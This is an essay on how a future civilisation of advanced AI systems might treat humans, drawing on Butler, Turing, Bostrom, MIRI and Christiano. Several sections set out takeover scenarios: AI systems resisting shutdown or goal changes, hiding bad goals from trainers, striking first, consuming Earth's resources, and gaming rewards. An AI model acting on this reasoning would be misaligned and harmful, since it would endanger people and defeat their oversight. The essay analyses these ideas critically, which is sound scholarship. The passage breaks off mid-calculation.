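# Would an AI civilisation be benevolent and share its advances, and what would become of human autonomy?

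## What is being asked

The question is how a civilisation of advanced AI systems would treat human beings in a possible future where those systems are more capable than people and no longer depend on them. It belongs to the philosophy of artificial intelligence and has roots in Victorian satire and the first years of electronic computing. People disagree about three things: what attitude such systems would take towards humans, whether they would share their knowledge and technology, and whether people could still run their own lives under a superior power, even a kind one.

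### Tools, single minds and civilisations

An AI civilisation is a large population of AI systems that runs its own economy, research and institutions and can continue without human labour. Nothing that exists today meets the last condition. A company may already run thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) at once, but people own the company, build and repair the data centres, and keep the power on. An AI system that would stop running without those people is still a tool, even when it does something its users didn't expect.

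An AI civilisation also differs from a single superintelligent system. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded corporations and the scientific community because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do worse than one person at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. On that reasoning, a civilisation of AI systems might not be a superintelligence, even if every member were one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the word to AI that surpasses the brightest human minds across all domains, or even the combined intelligence of humanity. AI that surpassed only the brightest individual minds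 would be enough to raise the question of how people would fare.

Bostrom left open whether there would be one such mind or many. Artificial minds are software, so after the first, each copy would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it, and great numbers could appear quickly. But it might be more efficient to put all the computing power into one mind. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British mathematician I. J. Good expected intelligent machines to link up and act as a single machine. He remarked that with tight enough communication it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several.

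The number of AIs still matters to the people living alongside them. Several AIs can disagree with each other, so humans might find protectors among them, or might suffer in a conflict that has nothing to do with humans. I. J. Good worried about such conflict and wanted there eventually to be only one machine, controlled by the United Nations.

### Goals and alignment

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. Someone who saves money only to buy a house will stop saving if they inherit one. The distinction also applies to machines if "wants" means only that the system reliably steers towards some outcome. Good pointed out that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, in reply to the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He added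 that perhaps machines could feel after all.

In Bostrom's examples, a superintelligence's final goal might be to serve humanity or to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

Alignment is the match between an AI system's aims and what its developers or users intend or value. What people intend can differ from what they value. A firm may intend its system to raise sales by any means, for example, and later be ashamed of the advertisements that did so. An aligned system also isn't necessarily benevolent towards everyone, since one perfectly aligned with a dictator serves the dictator. An AI civilisation that no longer takes orders is aligned with its makers only to the extent that the values they built into it have lasted.

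### Four attitudes that can look the same

Suppose that an AI civilisation keeps clean water running to a human city, year after year, and that the inhabitants cannot see its reasons.

The reason might be hostility, which means acting against humans because harming or removing them is an aim or a means. In that case the water keeps people calm and in one place until the civilisation is ready to get rid of them. Indifference means giving human interests no weight, so that any harm or benefit is a side effect. The civilisation might purify water to cool its machines, and the surplus might reach the town through old mains that nobody has bothered to close. Self-interested cooperation means treating humans well because it benefits the civilisation, and only for as long as it does. Perhaps the inhabitants do repairs that robots still do badly, and they need water to work well. Benevolence means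 giving human wellbeing weight for its own sake, so the civilisation supplies the water because people need it and would do so even if they had nothing to offer in return.

A benevolent civilisation has human wellbeing among its final goals, a merely cooperative one has it among its instrumental goals, and an indifferent one has it among neither. A hostile civilisation might want people gone as an end in itself, or because people could switch its systems off. In practice, hostility and indifference can have much the same effect. A town would die whether a hostile civilisation poisoned its reservoir to remove the people or an indifferent one drained it for coolant. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reported that nearly all the scientifically and philosophically informed accounts he had studied dismiss spontaneous malevolence as a human trait wrongly projected onto machines, and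 place the danger in indifference.

The inhabitants cannot tell the four attitudes apart until conditions change. For example, cheap repair robots would remove the reason to cooperate, and a new way of cooling would end the surplus. A long record of good treatment is therefore weaker evidence of benevolence than it looks, especially if it dates from a time when humans were still useful or could still fight back. A population of systems might also contain all four attitudes at once.

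### Why motive does not settle the rest

Even if we knew that a civilisation was kind, we would not know what it would share. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop technologies including the elimination of ageing, weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely, and fine-grained control of human mood and motivation. A civilisation that cared about people might for that reason share the first and withhold the other two. An indifferent civilisation might leave behind useful things, such as disused power stations or libraries of proofs, without intending people to have them.

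Autonomy is the capacity of a person or a people to form their own aims and act on them. It can vary independently of an AI civilisation's kindness and sharing. A generous civilisation could supply every medicine and machine people asked for and still decide, without consulting them, where cities may stand, how many children may be born and which experiments humans may run. A civilisation that ignored people might leave them poor and without knowledge of its science, but in full charge of their own affairs.

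### From Butler to Moravec

The split between comfort and self-rule appears in the earliest text of the debate, Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand who had recently read Darwin, sent it as a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. He wrote that people were building the creature that would succeed them as rulers of the earth, and he expected it to treat them well. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and Butler thought he would probably be better off domesticated than in his present wild state.

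Butler expected this because machines depended on people to feed them, mend them and above all make more of them, which he said people would always do. Such cooperation is self-interested and lasts only as long as the need does. Butler allowed that machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own, but he thought that day was very far off. Although he predicted that machines would be kind masters, he called for war to the death against every one of them, because he thought tending them was already a form of slavery. The tone is satirical, but the two judgements are compatible, since he thought people would be comfortable and saw that as a reason to revolt. Primrose (1960) noted in *Butler and Mesopotamia* that Butler later counted the letter as the first part of *Erewhon* (1872), his novel about a country that has destroyed its machines.

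The mathematician Alan Turing turned the idea from fiction into a forecast. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) named *Erewhon* as his model. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, included the passage in a timeline of early arguments about AI risk. In another remark from 1951, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing said that even if people stayed in charge, for example by cutting the electricity whenever it mattered, they would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Good behaviour by the machines would not repair that loss of standing.

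Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Since people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, they would have to rely on its goodwill, or at least its obedience, before they had any control. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), set control aside and described the machines as humanity's children and heirs.

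### Why the question is now argued in earnest

AI systems have begun to do a large share of the work of building AI systems, the step on which Good's argument depends and which Butler thought remote. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier pace, attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and judged AI not yet capable of highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. That estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and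 drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. By Anthropic's own index, which Mint described in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises, and Claude agents rated the roughly 15,000 activities behind the figure, according to Vlădescu (2026) in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*. OpenAI, also measuring itself, estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours,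 and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

All these figures concern research inside companies that people own and supply. They leave out the mines, power stations, chip factories and courts that a self-sustaining civilisation would also have to run. People disagree sharply about how quickly the rest might follow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Amadori and colleagues describe a large and varied group of experts who instead expect AI to take over many or most tasks while humans stay in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. They also describe others who do expect superintelligence soon but think its operators will control it and use it to dominate their rivals. If either group is right, no AI civilisation comes about, and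 how people fare still depends on other people. The question of its benevolence arises only if control passes to the systems themselves, whether through a sudden takeover or because they replace humans, one function after another, in the economy, politics and social life.

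## Hostility and indifference

The best-known argument that advanced AI would destroy humanity does not assume that the AI would hate anyone. It has four premises:

1. Goals are independent of intelligence (the orthogonality thesis).
2. Most final goals are easier to reach with more resources, with the system still running, and with nobody interfering.
3. Humans use resources that such a system could use, and they can interfere with it.
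4. A sufficiently powerful system could take those resources and remove the humans.

If all four hold, a powerful system whose final goals leave out human wellbeing would probably destroy people or the things they live on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, compares people in that position to crabgrass on a construction site in *The Problem* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its online companion, on the page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say an AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources to pursue some end of its own. They add that the book's title does not express complete certainty, and that they mean it as a person would who shouts "You'll die!" at a friend about to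 drink poison.

### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing malaria. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate action without some desire, but it doesn't depend on that view. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them.

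The thesis concerns what is possible. Bostrom noted that it does not imply that makers can easily give a superintelligence any goal they choose. He thought one that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. To show that an outcome is likely as well as possible, the argument needs an account of the goals AI systems will actually acquire.

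The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, thought Bostrom had shown that people could do little against a superintelligence that wanted them dead, but not that AI research was likely to produce one. Agar expected AI to gain the ability to act in the world gradually. The first AI agents would be clumsy, and their bad goals would be easy to spot. If a cleaning robot started ramming people, or a cancer-research system began advising people to smoke, engineers would notice and correct it, much as parents correct a child, but with the advantage that they could rewrite the offending code.

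As MIRI explains, engineers of modern AI design a learning algorithm, which then produces a neural network whose workings they mostly do not understand. They can change the network's behaviour by training it further, but training rewards what evaluators can see, and a system whose only goal is to avoid correction may behave just as well as one that shares its developers' values. MIRI also points to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and gave people a taste for sugar and fat. That taste used to lead them to nourishing food and now leads them to junk food. Evolution and training both produce goals close to what they rewarded, not arbitrary ones, but the difference may stay hidden until circumstances change.

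Developers still work much as Agar describes, finding bad behaviour in weak systems and training it away. His optimism depends on bad goals showing up while systems are still weak. If systems learn to hide a bad goal before they can do much damage, correcting visible failures gives little protection.

### The comparison with dogs

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* acknowledges that natural selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive animals, but offers dog breeding as a more hopeful comparison for AI. For thousands of years breeders removed dogs that attacked people, and most breeds are now friendly. Companies select AI systems in a similar way. When a chatbot encourages suicide, its developer hurries to stop the behaviour, because customers want systems that are safe and accurate. On this view, a desire for dominance comes from a particular evolutionary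 history that AI doesn't share.

The same essay admits that breeding has not fully tamed domestic animals. Dogs still bite, and cattle still fight for their lives at slaughter. MIRI makes a similar point about a trained tiger, which has learned that attacking its trainer brings punishment but does not care whether the trainer lives. A slightly cleverer tiger would see that killing the trainer would end the threat of the whip. Breeders may also select for the wrong traits. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose view the essay disputes, argues that competition between companies and between militaries already acts on AI as natural selection does, and will favour selfish systems.

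Human Progress counts an animal as domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and as feral if it escapes that control. By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people still decide which ones to build and release. An AI civilisation that designed its own successors would not be. The comparison therefore gives some reason to expect the first generation to be docile, but much less reason to expect this of later ones.

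### Resources, survival and a free hand

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It would resist being unplugged, because an unplugged robot plays no chess. It would also resist any change to its goal, because a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess. In the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro expected the robot to break into other machines to copy itself, and to acquire space, time, energy and matter without caring whom it hurt. He called these tendencies drives and defined them as present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he thought they could be avoided.

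Bostrom generalised the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals because these make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. Even a modest goal could lead to unlimited demand for resources. An AI that had to make just 32 paperclips might finish them and then use more and more resources checking the count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

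Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that more computing power would never lead a chess program to steal a computer, because the program searches only among legal moves and its goal has no meaning away from the board. This is right about chess programs, but AI agents are different. Developers give them web access and programming tools so that they can reach a goal by methods that nobody listed beforehand, and some of those methods may involve other people's property. Experiments can partly settle whether agents use such methods, and incidents with present systems already provide some evidence.

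Developers could also limit an agent's goals. An agent that stops when its task is done, and whose goal penalises every use of resources, has no reason to keep checking its paperclips. Instrumental convergence is a serious danger mainly in systems that pursue open-ended goals over long periods, but MIRI expects companies to build such systems because they are the most useful.

### Why not avoid people, or leave?

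Powerful species leave most weaker ones alone. People could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but swimming somewhere else is usually easier. They look after bees because bees pollinate crops. By analogy, an AI civilisation with the wrong goals would be more likely to ignore, avoid or cooperate with humans than to wipe them out. Greater power would not necessarily change this, because it would make avoiding humans and cooperating with them easier, as well as killing them.

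That is a good reply to the idea that a stronger party will usually choose extermination, but it is less effective against the concern about side effects, which grow with the scale of the stronger party's activities. People who plant oil palms in Borneo have nothing against orangutans, but their plantations replace the forest where orangutans live. Jellyfish have been less affected because few people want to build on the open sea. Cooperation can also end. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI might treat people well for years, then turn on them once it expected to calculate more digits without them.

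The machines might simply leave. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, argues that AI and people have no reason to compete for the same places. People live in a thin, wet layer on the surface of one planet, whereas AI works best in a cold vacuum and would prefer space, which is practically unlimited. Bostrom also expected expansion into space by self-replicating probes, because one successful probe could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe.

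Soares replied to this idea in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An indifferent AI can take both Earth and space, and it will use the Earth whenever it can gain more energy there than it uses to collect it. Even if the machines left, people might not survive, because the Earth would freeze if the machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. Stock's point about the vacuum is also only partly right, because a machine in space can lose heat only by radiating it and needs large radiators to do so. Above all, the machines would start on Earth, where the first mines, factories and launch sites would have to be.

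### Waste heat: a worked example

Suppose an AI civilisation on Earth wants more computers and is indifferent to people. It starts with as much power as humanity uses today, about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), and doubles its industry every year. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat.

The Earth absorbs roughly 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and stays at a steady temperature by radiating the same amount into space. If the new power stations use nuclear fusion, or sunlight that satellites collect and beam down, their heat is added to that of the sunlight, and the planet warms until it radiates the total. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature. The average surface temperature is now about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, so the new one would be roughly

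288 × (1 + waste heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^¼ kelvin.

After eight doublings the civilisation uses 5,120 terawatts, about 4% of the absorbed sunlight, and the Earth is 3 °C warmer. After ten it uses 20,480 terawatts, about 17%, and the warming is 11 °C. The formula leaves out water vapour and melting ice, which would increase the warming, and the oceans, which would delay it by some years. At 11 °C, humid heat would kill unprotected people across much of the tropics, and many crops would fail. Computers can work in air that is far too hot for people, so the civilisation would have little reason of its own to stop. It could avoid most of the extra heat by using solar panels on the ground, but panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover roughly the whole planet, including the oceans.

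MIRI thinks that self-copying machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. If this took ten doublings over three months, the machinery would have to double every nine days. Algae can grow that fast, but no factory can grow at anything near that rate. If the machinery doubled yearly, it would take about a decade. People would then see the danger coming, but that would help them only if they could still make the civilisation change course.

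The civilisation could predict the deaths exactly, and could prevent them by building more slowly or moving its industry into orbit. This might require only a very small sacrifice, but a completely indifferent civilisation would have no reason to make it.

### Enough power to do it

MIRI pictures a superintelligence as at least the equivalent of a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than people. They would do about two hundred years' worth of thinking every week. Their experiments would speed up less, but MIRI expects them to save time by running simulations and by using very small machines, which give results quickly.

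Agar doubted that any single AI would get so far ahead. He expected many AIs to develop side by side and to restrain unfriendly ones, as human communities restrain violent members. A commenter on *The problem*, the LessWrong version of MIRI's statement, objected that its conclusions rely on very fast progress, and suggested there might be several years in which people could work on systems of nearly human ability.

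Both objections are about how an AI civilisation might arise, and they matter a great deal to anyone trying to prevent a bad one. They matter less once a civilisation is more capable than humanity and runs without human labour. Such a civilisation could almost certainly remove people if it chose to. Its members might well restrain each other, but communities mostly protect their own members, and people might not count as members. Stock, who does not believe in such disasters, describes how an AI could bring one about with little violence, by spending a hundred years making itself part of everything people do, from transport to food preparation, and then switching itself off.

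### Striking first

An AI might also kill people because of what they could do to it, which counts as hostility even if the AI wishes nobody harm. An article in Scientific American gives the example of a robot told only to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off. Soares points out that people who have just built one superintelligence may also build a rival with different goals. He thinks it would be easier for the first AI to kill everyone than to catch every such attempt or build infrastructure that could withstand the rival.

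Whether an AI is better off attacking humans depends on its alternatives. Suppose it gives itself a 70% chance of surviving with its goals intact if it waits, and an 80% chance if it attacks. If it cares about nothing else, it attacks. If waiting gave it a 99.99% chance, it would attack only if attacking gave it an even higher one. A full game-theoretic model would also include the humans, since people who expect an attack may attack first.

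An AI that relies on people for electricity and chips would destroy itself by killing them, and an AI too weak to win would do better to behave well and wait. The motive to attack is therefore greatest at roughly equal strength, when the systems can keep themselves running and would probably win, but people still have weapons, data centres and the skill to build a rival. It fades as the AI's lead grows. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Soares that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources and have almost no chance of serious trouble from humanity. Another participant in the discussion thought that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with a human body.

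Killing people might still take fewer resources than guarding them, and a completely indifferent AI would choose whichever option took fewer, however small the difference. Christiano replied that because the difference was so small, even a slight preference for or against human survival would decide the outcome. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%.

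Christiano was more worried about war between AI systems, which he considered the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Growing a few days faster gains an AI civilisation as a whole almost nothing, but it can win a war for one side, and that side may seize what people need or ruin their environment in the rush to grow. Soares expects a single AI to pull ahead so quickly that such wars would be short. If Christiano is right, people could be in danger whenever AI powers fight each other, even long after humanity has stopped being a threat to them.

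## Whether greater intelligence would bring benevolence

If intelligence made minds kinder, an AI civilisation would become safer as it grew more capable, and hostility and indifference would be dangers mainly in its early years. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Superintelligence is Benevolence" among the standard objections to worrying about AI. The political scientist Rafizadeh wrote in Arab News in 2026 that the most intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest, and asked whether a mind far beyond ours might find cruelty and domination self-defeating. He added that he didn't mean intelligence in the traditional sense. If his sense already includes some kindness, it is unsurprising that the people he considers intelligent are kind, but a machine that designs better chips and weapons than anyone else may not be intelligent in that sense.

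A more careful version of the argument keeps the ordinary meaning of the word:

1. There are moral truths, or requirements of reason, that hold whatever anyone happens to want.
2. An intellect far superior to ours would find them.
3. Finding them would move it to act on them.
4. What they require is good for human beings.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) doubted the combined claim that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that whoever learns them will act on them. He called this claim the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and remarked that, if it were true, the laws of nature would guarantee that every sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter worked for the good.

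### Are there moral truths to find?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, like facts about the distance to the Moon. Immanuel Kant reached a similar result by arguing that reason itself forbids certain acts. Someone who borrows money on a promise she means to break relies on a practice that would collapse if everyone did the same, so Kant held that she cannot consistently will that everyone act as she does. Either view would support the argument, because a machine would face the same truths or requirements as people do.

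If both views are wrong, morality depends on something about the beings who have it, such as human sympathy or the agreements of human societies. An AI could then study human morality in great detail without adopting it, as an anthropologist studies a marriage custom. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of the specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 26% rejected it or leaned against it. Realism is therefore a defensible assumption but far from certain.

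Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear AI but think any goal is as good as any other can only say that human extinction is bad in their own ethics, and have no way of discussing it with someone who would welcome it. Häggström called this a straw man. He is sceptical of moral realism himself, yet he argues about the merits of ethical positions almost every day, because he and the people he argues with already care about many of the same things and can show each other what those concerns imply. A machine that shared none of those concerns would not offer that common ground. Someone who rejects moral realism can therefore still condemn extinction, but has no reason to expect a superintelligence to reach the same view by thinking harder.

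### Would a superior intellect find them?

If there are moral truths and people can discover some of them, a much better thinker could probably discover more. Bostrom made this point in 2003, writing that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people to the extent that ethics consists of reasoning and weighing evidence. He suggested asking it to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think about it. In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014), who regards most predictions of AI catastrophe as unscientific, also expects more intelligence to help an agent learn about ethics.

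The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suspects that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. His evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. If the same dependence holds in machines, engineers might not be able to make a generally capable AI insensitive to moral features without damaging its other abilities.

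An AI that has never felt pain could still learn a great deal about how bad it is, much as a colour-blind botanist can learn which berries are red by using instruments and asking other people. This is a reply to the objection that moral knowledge requires feeling. Assuming moral truths exist, the claim that a superintelligence would know them is probably the easiest part of the argument to accept. Dung grants for the sake of discussion that a superintelligence might give the world's best answers about what it ought to do and write the best papers on ethics, but he denies that it would therefore care.

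### Thinking about one's own goals

Müller and Cannon argued that the usual case for AI risk relies on two meanings of "intelligence". The prediction that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes general intelligence, a much greater form of the human ability to think about anything. The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns only skill at finding means to a given end. A generally intelligent agent could also ask whether the end was worth pursuing. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, might think about why they do it and take up something else.

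Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, whereas a general must keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An ordinary game program is like the soldier. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly better Go program that, like Omohundro's chess robot, looks beyond the board and realises that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. They see no reason why such a program would stop there and not also conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

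Häggström replied that the program could consider that thought but would reject it. It needs a standard to judge whether one goal is better than another, and its only standard is the number of games it wins. By that standard, killing everyone is not bad in itself. More intelligence would not change this conclusion, just as it would not make anyone more likely to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese.

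Häggström accepted that such a machine might change even its final goal if the change served the goal it already had. In his example, a stronger AI captures a machine that cares only about paperclips and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the machine refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites itself. The general in Müller and Cannon's comparison is in much the same position. She gives up the battle to win the war, and nothing in the story leads her to question whether the war is worth winning.

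Häggström also admitted that his reply is partly circular. He assumed that a machine can have a final goal that stays fixed while it thinks, which is false if the convergence argument is right. Bostrom had defended the assumption by comparing the machine to a friend. Someone who cares about you also wants to go on caring about you, so a friendly AI would not choose to become unfriendly, and by the same reasoning an unfriendly one would not choose to become friendly. But Bostrom restricted this to minds with a clearly identifiable top goal, and pointed out that people may not have one.

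Training could leave today's AI systems with a jumble of tendencies, more like a person's, rather than a single goal. Such an AI might well revise its goals when it thought about them, and the result would depend on what it cared about at the start. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, with the helpful idea of picturing an AI's goals as moving through a space of possible goals as it reflects, until they settle. Perhaps they can settle almost anywhere, or perhaps they always end at the one true morality. Or there may be a limited number of end points, some good for people and some terrible, in which case developers would have to start the AI close enough to a good one.

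### From knowing to caring

Kant thought that a fully rational being would act morally, contrary to Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate. If Kant was right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, then making an AI more intelligent should also improve its character.

The Kantian view depends on what "rational" means. It may refer only to skill at choosing means to an end, which is what makes a machine powerful. If it also includes responding to moral reasons, a machine could be very powerful without being very rational, just as a thief can plan a robbery perfectly while ignoring the reasons not to steal. The Kantian view is reassuring only if someone can show that a machine which ignores moral reasons will also be worse at physics, engineering or strategy. Railton's evidence about psychopaths suggests this, but it comes from human brains, and he does not claim that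 every possible superintelligence would be moral.

Moral internalism is another way to connect knowledge with action. In its strong form, it is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have at least some motivation to do it. In the survey that Dung cites, about 41% of the specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would favour both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

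Even strong internalism does not guarantee that a superintelligence would act on the moral claims it makes. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that when she calls something wrong, she is not making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because she uses the word only as other people use it. Dung applies this to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for this and implies only that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgement.

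This leaves a gap in the convergence argument. If knowing moral truths means being able to state and apply them correctly, a superintelligence would very likely know them but might not care. If it also requires caring, skill at reasoning doesn't guarantee that the machine will have moral knowledge. Weaker forms of internalism leave even more room for a machine that knows moral truths but doesn't act on them, because they say only that moral judgements motivate psychologically normal people, or that stronger desires can defeat the motivation.

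Dung adds some evidence from current engineering. In reinforcement learning, developers define a numerical reward and train a system to collect as much of it as possible. Systems have become extremely good at collecting rewards that make no sense. For instance, some AI systems trained on video games found that they could score by moving in circles forever, and did that instead of playing the game. So far, a system's skill has varied independently of its goal. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only certain rewards can produce them, there may be goals that a superintelligence could not have.

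These objections refute the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but they don't show that it probably won't be. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk often prove that a clever, amoral mind is possible and then proceed as if they had proved it likely. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, did go further than arguing for possibility. They considered whether an AI might treat people well because doing so was useful to it, because it had a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it valued human welfare for its own sake, and they judged each of these either insufficient or unlikely to come about unless designers worked for it. On the whole, the evidence favours their view. If an AI civilisation turns out to be kind, the reason is more likely to be how people made the first systems than how clever the later ones became.

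### Did knowledge make people kinder?

One version of the argument relies on history rather than philosophy. Over the past three centuries, people have learned vastly more about the world, and most countries have abolished slavery and judicial torture. In a shorter essay with the same title as his paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany.

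There were exceptions, which count against the claim that intelligence guarantees benevolence. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in physics, publicly supported Hitler. More than half of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates, and their education made them more effective at organising it.

Knowledge has done the same for whole societies. In the nineteenth century the most scientifically advanced countries conquered much of Africa and Asia, using quinine to protect soldiers from malaria and machine guns to kill opponents. At Omdurman in 1898, an army under British command killed more than 10,000 Sudanese in a morning and lost about fifty men. Factory farming also depends on science. Farmers could not easily keep chickens indoors all year until researchers discovered vitamin D in the 1920s. People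 now slaughter about 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, although biologists know more than ever about what animals can feel. Many shoppers agree that factory farming is wrong and buy its products anyway, so moral knowledge often fails to change behaviour even in a species with strong natural sympathies.

The improvements were real, but they came only partly from greater knowledge. People also fought for them: enslaved people revolted, workers went on strike, and women campaigned for decades for the vote. Chickens can do none of this, and their treatment became worse while the treatment of most human groups improved. Unlike chickens, people living under an AI civilisation could argue their case, but they would have little hope of winning by force or by withholding their labour.

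Where knowledge did make people kinder, it probably did so because they already had some sympathy. An angler who dislikes causing pain will behave differently after learning that fish feel it, but that knowledge alone would not give a machine without this dislike a reason to change. Someone who believes that intelligence leads to benevolence can reply that humans are not yet intelligent enough, and that a far more intelligent mind would complete the moral progress they have begun. That may be true, but human history cannot confirm it because no human has been that intelligent.

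### What an impartial AI might decide

Suppose all these difficulties have answers, and an AI civilisation discovers the true morality and acts on it. The philosophers Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, say that for safety's sake we want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman". Whether such machines would be safe for people depends on how the true morality requires people to be treated.

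Classical utilitarianism says that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that applies this to an AI. If pleasure is the only good, the AI should turn as much matter as it can into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the AI would have strong moral reasons to replace them.

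A less exotic calculation leads in the same direction. Humanity's 20 terawatts come to 2,500 watts per person, so a life of 80 years takes about 6.3 × 10¹² joules. Now suppose that the AI could spend the same energy on digital minds that enjoy their lives as much as people do. *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives figures that work out at about 10²⁷ computer operations for one emulated human life, meaning a lifetime of running a copy of a human brain in software. The energy of one human life would then support

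6.3 × 10¹² × (operations per joule) ÷ 10²⁷ digital lives.

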